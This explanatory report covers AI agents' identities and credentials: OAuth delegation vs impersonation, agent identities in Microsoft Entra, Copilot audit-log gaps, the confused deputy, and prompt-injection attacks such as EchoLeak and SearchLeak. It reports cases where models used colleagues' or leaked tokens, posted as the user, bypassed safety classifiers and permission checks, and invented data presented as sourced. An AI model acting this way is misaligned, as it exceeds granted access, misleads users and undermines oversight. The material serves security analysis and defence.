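Anthropic had found similar behaviour before the PocketOS deletion. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report Anthropic published with the model, describes two cases from use inside the company. In one, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to change a project's code) on GitHub. The model was not logged in, and instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for a credential, found another person's personal access token on an internal system and used it. Anthropic writes that the model was aware whose token it was.

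In this case the user wanted the pull request, but the token's owner had not agreed to anything, and GitHub would normally treat that owner as the one who made the request. A request therefore counts as intended only if both the result and the use of the credential were intended. At PocketOS the two were easy to confuse, because Crane was in charge of both the task and the token.

In the other case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer it was running on. It used the token to post its question from its user's account to a chatbot in a public channel. Colleagues who saw the message would have had reason to think the user had written it.

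Anthropic notes that the model had intentionally been given broad permissions on that computer, and one can reasonably argue that those permissions covered what it did. A person who gives an assistant broad access to a machine can expect it to use what is there, and developers often want that. For example, a token in a project's own settings file, with a name that matches the task, is meant for the project's programs to use, and few users would object if the assistant used it too.

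Broad access to a machine is weak evidence that an assistant may use any particular credential on it. The user may have forgotten the credential, as people forget most of their unused permissions, or it may belong to somebody else. A better test is whether the credential's owner would be surprised to learn that the assistant had used it. An assistant that can't tell can ask, though this briefly interrupts the work.

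Written warnings do not reliably stop a model either. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 once used an internal tool in an unsupported way by setting an environment variable. The variable's name included a warning that anyone who used it for something else would be fired.

To find cases that staff had not reported, Anthropic had another model check about 10% of the actions that Opus 4.6 took in internal use. The check found "occasional" incidents of the same kinds, including aggressive attempts to acquire tokens and the use of overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic gives no rate, so "occasional" could mean a few cases or a few hundred. Yang and colleagues also found the use of overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed, in simulated tasks.

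Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 gave mixed results. In more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which risked destroying data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also gave both models tasks on a simulated computer where it had blocked the intended solution but left a tempting shortcut, such as taking credentials to get past a login page. Opus 4.6 took the worst shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it more often got round obstacles in other ways that the user had probably not intended, even when its instructions discouraged this.

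These results are compatible with what happened at PocketOS. A model can be more careful on average than its predecessor and still delete someone's database, especially when many thousands of people use it. The result on instructions matters more for Crane's case because he had relied on written rules in the project's configuration.

### Keys from the public internet

A model with internet access can also find strangers' credentials. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports of unexpected behaviour. In one, a model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. When it could not get the figures, it searched public GitHub repositories for API keys that people had published by mistake. It also tried to sign up with temporary email addresses, according to a Romanian report, Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente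 de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. One key worked, but it gave access only to metadata, which describes the data without containing the figures. The model then invented the figures and presented them as coming from the requested source.

This happened on 15 May 2026, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) places the behaviour in training, so no customer had asked the question. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes the use of the key as "without authorisation", meaning that the key's owner had not agreed to it. In access-control terms, the service did authorise the request, since the key worked.

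The case also shows why an administrator may be unable to work out an assistant's effective authority. On an isolated machine, the administrator only has to count the credentials in files the assistant can read. If the assistant can search the internet, the count must also include every working key ever published by accident, and nobody has a list of those.

Some online services send a token to every visitor. In October 2026, Anthropic published a review of unintended actions by its models, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two cases involving tokens. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. In internal use, the same model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard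 to query a database without paying. The agencies normally charged for both sets of data.

These cases are milder than the GitHub case because the agencies had themselves sent out the tokens, and a human programmer might have used them the same way. Still, the agencies had supplied them so that their own web pages would work, and using one to avoid a fee went beyond that purpose. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. It described most of the behaviour in the review as persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. A month earlier, in its assessment of more serious security incidents, Anthropic had used the word "recklessness" for a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

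Training may contribute to this behavior. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. A model that scored well in training by getting past obstacles may treat a login page as one more obstacle. The repairs do not prove that those environments caused the token cases. Anthropic also tested new detection and blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and the tools blocked all of them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like.

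### How often it happens

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its six reports describe individual instances and do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the tests for its GPT-6.2 models now cover whether agents bypass explicit denials or exceed their permissions in realistic work environments.

Anthropic reports related behaviours in a system card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, a more recent model. Internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also caught the model starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. Together these behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

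An agent needs one completion, or model reply, for each pass through its loop. The share of tasks with at least one such incident is at most the share of completions with one, multiplied by the number of completions per task. If 0.01% of completions have an incident, then at most 1% of 100-completion tasks do. A company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day could have up to ten with an incident. The true number could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and several incidents may fall in the same task. It could also be higher, because the monitoring may miss some incidents. The figure doesn't show how many of the incidents, if any, involved a credential that the model had found.

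## Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

When Claude Opus 4.6 posted its question in Slack from its user's account, colleagues saw the user's name on the message. A service can detect an assistant's involvement only if the credential it receives identifies the assistant as well as the user. Security specialists call this delegation, and they use the term impersonation when the credential identifies only the user.

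The usual definitions of impersonation and delegation come from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as an extension of OAuth. In impersonation, a program receives the user's rights within some limits, and the service it connects to can't distinguish it from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for the user.

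"Impersonation" is a technical term here and does not imply fraud. A company may choose it because, for example, an older system has no field for anyone but the user. The company can limit it to certain operations or to a few minutes.

### The same request with two tokens

Suppose Dana asks an office copilot to reply to a supplier. The copilot holds a token from Dana's sign-in, but the mail server accepts only tokens meant for mail. Under RFC 8693, the copilot sends Dana's token to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and asks for one that the mail server will accept. If it sends only Dana's token, delegation is impossible. The new token, once decoded, might look like this:

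```
{ "iss":   "https://login.example-firm.com",
  "aud":   "https://mail.example-firm.com",
  "sub":   "dana@example-firm.com",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "exp":   1796472000 }
```

Here "iss" is the server that issued the token, "aud" is the service it is for, and "sub" is the subject, the person whose rights it carries. The expiry time, "exp", is in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon UTC on 5 December 2026. Nothing in the token refers to the copilot.

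The copilot can also send a token that proves its own identity. The server may then issue a token with an extra field, "act", short for actor:

```
{ "iss":   "https://login.example-firm.com",
  "aud":   "https://mail.example-firm.com",
  "sub":   "dana@example-firm.com",
  "act":   { "sub": "office-copilot" },
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "exp":   1796472000 }
```

Authorisation servers normally sign their tokens, so the copilot can't delete the "act" field without making the token invalid. But the server's policy determines whether the field is included, so a copilot that has properly identified itself can still get a token that names only Dana.

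A mail server and a code host would probably log the two kinds of token like this:

| Service | Token with only the user | Token with the user and an actor |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Dana sent a message to the supplier | office-copilot sent a message to the supplier for Dana |
| Code host | Dana pushed three commits to "webshop" | coding-assistant pushed three commits to "webshop" for Dana |

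The entries that mention an assistant depend on the service copying the "act" field into its log. RFC 8693 has a rule for how services use the field in access decisions, but none for logging. A service could check the actor and still record only Dana.

By these definitions, an assistant that uses a developer's stored login or personal access token impersonates the developer. Using a GitHub App's user token is closer to delegation, because GitHub marks the app's involvement. An assistant that works under a shared identity acts on its own behalf, so this is neither impersonation nor delegation. When Opus 4.6 used a colleague's token to open a pull request, it impersonated someone who had not agreed to this.

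### Which agent may act, and how far its access goes

RFC 8693 has another optional field, "may_act", which identifies a program that is allowed to act for the user. Dana's sign-in token might contain this:

```
"may_act": { "sub": "office-copilot" }
```

When a program presents Dana's token to request a new one, the authorisation server can check whether this field names that program and refuse if it doesn't. The check works for both impersonation and delegation, but it happens only when a program exchanges one token for another. The PocketOS agent sent the token it had found straight to Railway, so a "may_act" field would not have stopped it.

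The standard doesn't specify how a service should combine the user's rights with the agent's. GitHub and Microsoft both allow only what the two have in common. If U is the set of operations and resources open to the user, and A is the set open to the agent, a delegated token covers at most

U ∩ A

Suppose Dana can use her own mailbox and approve payments. The copilot may read and send mail for any employee it is working for, but has no access to payments. When it works for Dana, it can use only her mailbox. It can't approve payments, even though Dana can, and it can't open her manager's mail unless the manager is the one asking.

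This limit doesn't depend on the task, so if Dana wanted only a summary of the supplier's emails, the permission to send mail is still excess privilege. The limit also applies to one token at a time, so it doesn't restrict what the copilot can do with any other credential it can reach.

The intersection also gives weaker protection when one agent passes work to another. RFC 8693 allows a token to record the chain of agents by nesting the "act" field for each earlier agent inside the field for the one after it. But a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the user and the current agent, and the earlier agents are listed only for information. Suppose the copilot has no access to payroll files and passes a job to a reporting agent that does. If Dana can open those files, the reporting agent can too, and the copilot may get their contents in its reply. To prevent this, the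 authorisation server has to narrow the scope when it issues the reporting agent's token.

The record of who passed work to whom is unreliable. According to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026), the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or checking a chain of actors across several exchanges.

### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

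Companies use Microsoft Entra to manage their employees' accounts and control sign-in. Entra now also has accounts for agents. A company first creates a blueprint, which is a template for a kind of agent, and then creates one or more agent identities from it, each for a particular running agent.

An agent identity can act without a user or on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft calls the second case an "on-behalf-of" flow, and it amounts to delegation as RFC 8693 defines it. The company can also give the identity an agent's user account, so that colleagues can email it or mention it in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, as they would a person.

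In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary tested each arrangement and examined the logs. He explains that a user first has to consent to the agent's blueprint, and the agent can then do only what both its own permissions and the user's roles allow. Entra also blocks agents from getting most of the dangerous permissions, such as the one for changing every user's account.

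Microsoft logs each of these under the type of account it most resembles. Changes to a blueprint appear as changes to an application, and the creation of an agent's user account appears as "Add user", just as for a new employee. The "agentType" field identifies agents, but a program that collects the logs through Microsoft Graph receives the value for an agent's user account only if its request includes a special header. A company that overlooks this could fail to recognise some of its agents.

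### An invoice nobody remembers sending

Graeber staged an incident with his own account in a test environment. On 8 May 2026, an agent emailed a made-up finance chief at another company from his mailbox, with the subject "Here is your invoice". He then worked through the logs as an investigator would.

| Log | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox audit record | UserId | Graeber's account |
| | AgentId | The identifier of the agent |
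| | ClientIP | An address belonging to Microsoft |
| Graph activity log | IPAddress | The address the request really came from |
| | Scopes | The token's permissions, including sending mail |
| Sign-in log | AppDisplayName | "Agent001", the agent's name |
| | agentType | "agenticAppInstance", meaning an agent identity |
| | agentSubjectType | "notAgentic", meaning that the agent acted for a person |

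The mailbox record alone would have shown that an agent was involved and whom it acted for. But an investigator relying on it would have pursued the wrong network address and had only a long code to identify the agent. Graeber found the rest by matching the records on a token identifier that appears in all three logs. He still had to infer the on-behalf-of flow from the combination of "agenticAppInstance" and "notAgentic", because no field records it directly. An investigator in a hurry could easily mistake "notAgentic" for proof that no agent was involved.

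Graeber's consent appears in a separate audit log, about 21 minutes before the email. Its type is "AllPrincipals", which in Entra means that the consent covers every user in the organisation. The mailbox record has "SaveToSentItems" set to false, so the sender would not find a copy in his sent messages.

The intersection rule did limit the agent. Graeber's account was a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, according to a role code in the Graph log, but the token covered only his mail and mailbox settings, basic profile data and read access to the company's groups. An agent with his full powers could have done far worse than send an invoice, although a fake invoice can still be costly.

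None of these logs can show whether Graeber asked for the email. The entries could have been the same whether he had asked the agent to chase an unpaid bill or a malicious document had led the agent to send the email, because the request was authenticated and authorised either way. An investigator would need the conversation between the user and the agent, and perhaps everything the agent had read, to establish intention.

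In an earlier test, Graeber gave an agent its own user account, called MrRoboto4, and had it post a link in a Teams channel. Teams showed readers that the sender was an agent, but the audit record of the message had an ordinary-looking user name and the same user type as the record of the colleague who reported the message. An agent with its own account is therefore easy to mistake for an employee in the audit log, especially if the company gives it a human name. The sign-in log identified the account as an agent's and linked it to "Agent001", but neither log connected the message with any person who might have asked for it.

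### Summaries missing from the Copilot audit log

A token can correctly identify the user while the audit log omits what the assistant did. In 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file for a signed-in user, with that user's permissions, without recording the access in the company's audit log.

When a user asks Copilot about a file, the log should contain a "CopilotInteraction" record that identifies both the user and the Copilot application. According to Microsoft's documentation, the record's "AccessedResources" field lists all files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer, including their sensitivity labels, such as "confidential".

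Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found the gap in the audit log on 4 July 2025. While testing a product feature that depended on the log, he noticed that some entries were missing. He then found that he could cause this by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* is his account of the discovery and his dealings with Microsoft.

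The trick suggests that Copilot's logging depended on the links in its answers, not on which files it opened. Microsoft gave Korman no such explanation, so this is only a guess. If the guess is right, the design was fragile, because users could change what was logged by rewording a request. An employee planning to leave with confidential information could have had Copilot summarise one document after another without those summaries showing up in the log.

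Korman reported the gap to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the report was still marked "reproducing", the stage at which Microsoft tries to confirm a problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that the full fix would come on 17 August and that he could publish the day after that.

Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues CVE numbers when customers need to act, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue the numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to do. Microsoft then told Korman that it had classed this flaw as "important", which is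 below "critical". He accepts that this fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft had a point that customers didn't have to install anything, but their old logs were still incomplete, and some companies rely on those logs to meet legal duties or as evidence in lawsuits. A hospital that has to know who opened patients' records, for instance, can't learn from an unannounced fix that its log for the spring may have gaps. If it were told, it couldn't restore the missing entries, but it could stop treating their absence as proof that nobody had read a file.

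The gap was also older than Korman first thought. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, so Microsoft had a year's public notice.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many audit log entries are missing. Korman thinks any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 probably has an incomplete log. He infers this from having found the problem by accident, which makes it plausible but doesn't show how often it happened. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* relies only on his post, and Microsoft's reasons are known mainly from his quotations.

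Companies that use assistants from several makers may have gaps in their audit records. Microsoft includes records for its own Copilots in its standard audit service, but it charges by use for records of other makers' AI applications, which companies have to switch on.

### Should every agent have its own identity?

Specialists disagree about how far to separate agents from their users. Some want every agent to have its own identity that services can recognise. The alternative is for the agent to use the user's identity, as a text editor or web browser does.

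Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) make one of the fullest arguments for giving agents separate identities in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft whose six authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. They treat an agent as a workload (a running program, in industry terms) and require each one to have its own unique identifier and credentials. The credentials should be short-lived, and the language model must never have access to them. When the agent works for a user, the token identifies both the agent and the user.

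If an agent has its own identity, separate from the employee's, an administrator can disable it when it misbehaves without locking out the employee. The company can also give the agent fewer permissions than the employee, which the intersection rule depends on, and look up everything that agent did. IDPro's *Assembly Required* calls an agent whose credentials don't tie it to an identity "essentially a privileged insider with no audit trail".

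Letting an assistant act under the user's identity is simpler than giving it its own account, because the company's existing access rules apply without changes. It also makes clear that the user is responsible for the result, just as a developer who runs a script is responsible for what it does. Other everyday tools, such as spellcheckers, don't have their own accounts either. According to the Financial Times's sources, AWS treated its AI tools this way.

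The comparison with a spellchecker fits an assistant that suggests the rest of a line much better than an agent that chooses its own steps, because the user may learn of the agent's actions only afterwards, from the log. If the log names only the user, the user can't easily show that the agent took an action, and a dishonest user can blame the agent for something the user did.

However, a separate identity for the agent can't replace the user's, because an agent that acts only as itself has the drawbacks of a shared identity. The stronger proposal is to identify both the agent and the user. This also keeps the main advantage of borrowing the user's identity, which is a record of whom the agent worked for.

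Critics at the IETF mostly object to how the draft defines an agent. According to the IETF's notes from a July 2026 meeting, several people supported the draft, but one opposed it at that stage because it conflated definitions. Another did not believe all agents were workloads, and asked whether a program with only an identifier and a secret would count as one.

Participants in the same meeting discussed agents that start helper agents. The helpers often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request seems to come from that one agent. To give each helper its own identity, a company would have to create and retire identities constantly, because many agents run for only seconds or minutes. It would also have to decide when two runs of a program count as the same agent.

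Separate identities are also of limited use on a developer's laptop, where an assistant with its own GitHub identity may still be able to use the developer's stored login to impersonate them.

People who agree that tokens should identify both the user and the agent still disagree about how. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in "client_id", an existing field for the application that requested the token. McGuinness (2026) objects in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that this field often fails to identify the agent. For example, a company may register its assistant platform once and run fifty different agents on it, all with the same "client_id". McGuinness would put the agent in the "act" field and add a standard way to state whether the subject or actor is a person, a service or an AI agent. Kasselman seems close to this view. He wrote in the chat at a June meeting, which the IETF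 (2026) published, that the "act" field may help fill a gap.

### The state of the standards

RFC 8693 is a finished standard, so a company that controls its own authorisation server can already issue tokens with an "act" field. But there is still no agreement on how to use the field for agents, especially when a request passes from one company to another. A participant who works on the Model Context Protocol said in June that large companies ask about agent authentication in every conversation, according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

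Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports a count of more than 70 draft proposals submitted to the IETF's OAuth group alone. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a member complaining, at a meeting about agents and OAuth, that there was too much for one person to read. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it. An expired draft has not necessarily been rejected, but it is not a sound basis for a product.

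An early draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), would have had users consent to a particular agent, which the application would identify in the consent request. Later drafts use signatures as proof. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that every agent in a chain sign its own step, so that a later agent can't invent the history. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the "act" field with a signed record of what the user saw and agreed to.

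| Draft | Latest version | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | August 2025 | Expired in February 2026 |
| McGuinness, actor profile | April 2026 | Version expired on 1 November 2026 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | June 2026 | Expires on 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness, signed steps | July 2026 | Expires on 5 January 2027 |
| Liu and colleagues | July 2026 | Expires on 7 January 2027 |
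| Kasselman and colleagues | July 2026 | Replaced by a working group draft in September 2026 |

Only the draft by Kasselman and colleagues has reached an IETF working group. That group, WIMSE, works on identities for programs and has taken over the draft to revise it. The adopted version mostly explains how to combine existing standards, so it won't settle every question about "act". The tasks in a charter text for the IETF's OAuth group include new mechanisms for agents that act across several organisations. For now, a company that buys assistants from several makers can expect each to identify itself differently.

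### Who sent the email?

The definitions are clear when an agent sends a request with a token, but harder to apply when a person and an assistant share the work.

Suppose the copilot drafts the reply to the supplier, and Dana reads it and presses "send" in the mail program. RFC 8693 notes that neither impersonation nor delegation is involved when someone acts directly on their own behalf. Dana sent the email, so a log with only Dana's name is correct. If the company also wants to know who wrote the text, it needs a record of drafting, which is separate from tokens.

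Now suppose Dana clicks "approve" in the copilot's window and the copilot sends the email. Dana made the same decision and the supplier receives the same text, but this time the mail server receives the copilot's token. The action counts as delegation if the token identifies the copilot and as impersonation if it doesn't. Kasselman and colleagues would not accept Dana's click alone as authorisation. They want the authorisation server to confirm it, for example through a notification on Dana's phone, so that the agent can't simply report that she agreed. The click may also be weak evidence of Dana's intention, since people sometimes approve things they haven't read.

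The supplier may see none of this. The mail server can log the copilot as the actor, so its records show delegation. But the email arrives from Dana's address, and the supplier can't tell it from one Dana sent. To find out, the supplier has to ask Dana's company, which has the audit log.

### Who wrote the code?

A commit has its own kind of attribution. When a coding assistant on Dana's laptop makes one, Git copies the author's name and email address from Dana's settings. The result might look like this:

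```
Author: Dana <dana@example-firm.com>

    Fix rounding in invoice totals

    Co-authored-by: Coding Assistant <assistant@example.com>
```

The last line is a common way to credit a second author, and some assistants add it. But both names are plain text, so Dana could add the line for an assistant that did nothing or delete it after the assistant did everything, and Git would accept the commit either way. An "act" field is better evidence because the authorisation server signs it.

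The token used to push the commit to GitHub is separate from the author line. If the assistant pushed it with Dana's stored login, GitHub's log also shows Dana's account, whether she checked every line or was away while the assistant worked. A digital signature on the commit doesn't prove that Dana made or approved it either, because an assistant on her laptop may be able to sign with her key.

GitHub's cloud agent avoids most of this confusion because it signs its commits as Copilot. A local assistant could also use a separate account, as long as it can't reach the developer's login. Companies would still have to decide what the author line means. Dana's name belongs there if the line shows who is responsible for the code, even if the assistant wrote it, but it should show which program made the change if investigators use it to find out what happened.

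### When the user has gone

An agent may also keep working after its user has stopped. Suppose Dana sets an agent to send a report every Monday and then leaves the company. The agent's token still identifies Dana as the person it acts for, although Dana no longer has any rights there.

RFC 8693 doesn't guarantee that the agent's access ends when Dana's does. The exchange happens once and doesn't tightly link the two tokens, so cancelling Dana's sign-in token doesn't by itself cancel the agent's. The standard suggests short token lifetimes to limit abuse. A one-hour token would stop working soon after Dana leaves, unless the agent also has a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones. The standard allows refresh tokens for work that continues when the user is away, such as a Monday report.

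The company could give the agent its own identity and permission for this one report. The log would then be accurate, but someone would still have to be responsible for the agent after Dana leaves.

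## The confused deputy, or an assistant whose access serves someone else

When a token identifies both Dana and her copilot, the mail server can verify that the copilot works for Dana, but not that it is doing what she wants. If the copilot reads a stranger's email and follows an instruction in it, the stranger is using Dana's access without holding a token. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate access and somebody who lacks that access gets the program to act for them. A "deputy" here is anyone who acts with somebody else's authority.

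### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the computer architect Norm Hardy explained the idea with a story he called "nearly true". It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used and wrote these statistics to a file in a system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in that folder. The same folder held the company's billing records.

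One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler's permission covered the folder. The compiler then overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

| What the compiler wrote | Who chose the file | Whose access should have counted | Whose access did count |
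|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Tymshare | The compiler's | The compiler's |
| Debugging output | The user | The user's | The compiler's |

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the person running it, and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare could not fix this by making the compiler refuse to write to any file in the system folder, because some users had good reason to write there. The compiler could be made to refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update it whenever the folder gained another sensitive file.

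Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using. Other programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, some of which had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who may not write to the billing file would have no write capability for it to give the compiler.

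### How it differs from a stolen password and from excess privilege

A thief with Dana's password can sign in from anywhere and do whatever Dana can do, until she changes it. An outsider who confuses Dana's copilot never has her password or token, and can use only the parts of her access that the copilot can be made to use. Changing the password wouldn't stop the outsider, because the copilot would keep working under the new sign-in. The request also looks normal on the service's side, because it comes from the usual program with a valid token.

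An assistant can have excess privilege for years without causing harm. Tymshare's compiler had it too, since it could write to a whole folder but needed to write only to the statistics file. Cutting its permission down to that file would not have solved the problem. Hardy notes that the statistics file also needs protection, because a user could name it as the destination for debugging output and the compiler would overwrite it.

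An office copilot can leak information even when it has only the permissions its task requires. Suppose Dana asks her copilot to answer a supplier, and the answer depends on earlier emails. The copilot needs to read her mail and send one message. Text in the supplier's email could lead it to include the price a competitor offered, using only those two permissions.

PocketOS does not fit the definition, because no outsider was directing the agent or gaining anything from the deletion.

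### Why language models are easy to confuse

Hardy's compiler kept its own file name separate from the user's, so a programmer could apply a different rule to each. A language model has no equivalent separation that would let a programmer do this.

On the website of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, compares this with an older weakness. SQL is the language in which many programs send requests to databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a form on a website, and a carelessly written website makes it part of its own request. Programmers can prevent this by sending the request and the visitor's text separately:

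```
request = "SELECT room FROM bookings WHERE guest = ?"
database.run(request, guest_name)
```

The database puts the visitor's text where the question mark is and treats it as a name, even if it looks like a command. An assistant instead puts the email in the same history as its instructions:

```
prompt = instructions + email_text
reply = model(prompt)
```

The model only predicts what comes next in that text. Developers can mark the email as data and train the model to give such text less weight. These measures make attacks harder and mistakes rarer, but they don't rule mistakes out, because the model still infers how to treat each passage from the text itself. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they can fix SQL injection.

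Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security startup Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that agents' basic flaw is handling trusted and untrusted text in one process. He compared them to "a person that does everything he reads". He thinks redesigning the models, or the applications around them, could separate trusted from untrusted text.

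The disagreement matters to a company deciding whether to wait for a fix or plan for an assistant that will sometimes obey the wrong text. David C recommends planning for it, with limits that ordinary software enforces, and advises against using a language model at all where a company can't tolerate the remaining risk. For coding assistants, the research so far gives little reason to wait. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences rely on the model's judgement, which is what an attacker tries to mislead.

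### EchoLeak

Aim Security found the first widely reported case in an office copilot. In January 2025, after about three months of examining Microsoft 365 Copilot, its researchers discovered that an outsider could extract a company's data by sending an employee an email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and published it on 11 June 2025.

The email contained instructions that the reader would not notice. When Copilot came across it among the employee's messages, it could follow the instructions, collect internal data and send it to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. According to Gruss, Copilot would also conceal where the instructions had come from. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past several protections, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect such instructions.

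Copilot had the employee's access, so emails, spreadsheets and chats were all at risk. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. The company also stated in its disclosure, which SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* summarises, that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers could not easily have confirmed this from their own records, because Copilot's audit log still had the gap that Zack Korman reported to Microsoft that July. Microsoft may have better records.

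Microsoft fixed the flaw on its side, so customers had nothing to install. The fix took five months, which Gruss considers very long. A first attempt in April was not enough, and in May Microsoft found more problems related to the flaw. Gruss attributes part of the delay to the problem's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft also said it was adding more layers of defence.

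In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recognised a pattern he had seen in a dozen other products, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system with this pattern has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. An office copilot has the first two by design. Its makers can only try to close off the third, and data can leave a modern office program in many ways.

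Closing every route by which data can leave would stop theft but not every harm. An outsider whose text gets an assistant to change a supplier's bank details in the accounts doesn't need any data to come back.

### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers at the data security company Varonis extracted data from the same family of products in another way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes their attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, a tool for searching a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim had to click once on a link to a real Microsoft address. Copilot treated text in the link as though the victim had typed it, and began to search.

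Two other weaknesses, of kinds web developers have known about for years, let the results leak. One of Microsoft's filters took effect slightly too late, and an attacker could use another Microsoft service, which the page trusted, to send data to an outside address. Varonis argues that neither weakness would have been much use without the instruction to Copilot.

Copilot could search whatever the victim had permission to open, including salary lists, meeting notes and acquisition plans if the victim worked with them. The most urgent risk came from ordinary email. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that security codes and password-reset links in an inbox often remain valid for several minutes.

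Varonis slightly overstates the attack when it writes that the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access" without ever signing in. The researchers showed that Copilot could read and leak data, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) also describes only information disclosure. Neither source describes a way for the attacker to edit files or send mail as the victim. However, a stolen reset link could give the attacker full control of the victim's account on another service.

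In the same advisory, dated 4 June, Microsoft says it knows of no exploitation, has fully mitigated the flaw, and needs no action from customers. It rated SearchLeak critical and gave it a CVE number, which the gap in Copilot's audit log did not receive.

The Next Web overstates the pattern when it counts three such disclosures in six months, each getting past protections that the previous fix should have established. EchoLeak and SearchLeak were a year apart. The third, Reprompt, was a similar one-click attack that Varonis had found earlier, and it affected Copilot Personal, the version for private users. But the Reprompt technique also worked on the product for companies, which surprised Varonis and suggests that Microsoft had fixed the flaw in one product without checking whether its others had it too.

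### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Copilot Cowork carries out longer jobs across Microsoft's office programs, such as preparing a report and scheduling the meeting to discuss it. Microsoft offered companies a preview in the spring of 2026. It runs in the cloud under the user's delegated identity and, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), "inherits every share its user has". PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI products that companies buy.

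Microsoft promised in *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), a notice to customers dated 30 March, that Cowork would require the user's explicit approval before sending emails or Teams messages, changing meetings, or editing or moving files. The notice makes no exception for any recipient.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May, reports that when Cowork wrote to the user it was working for, the message was sent immediately, and users had no setting to change this.

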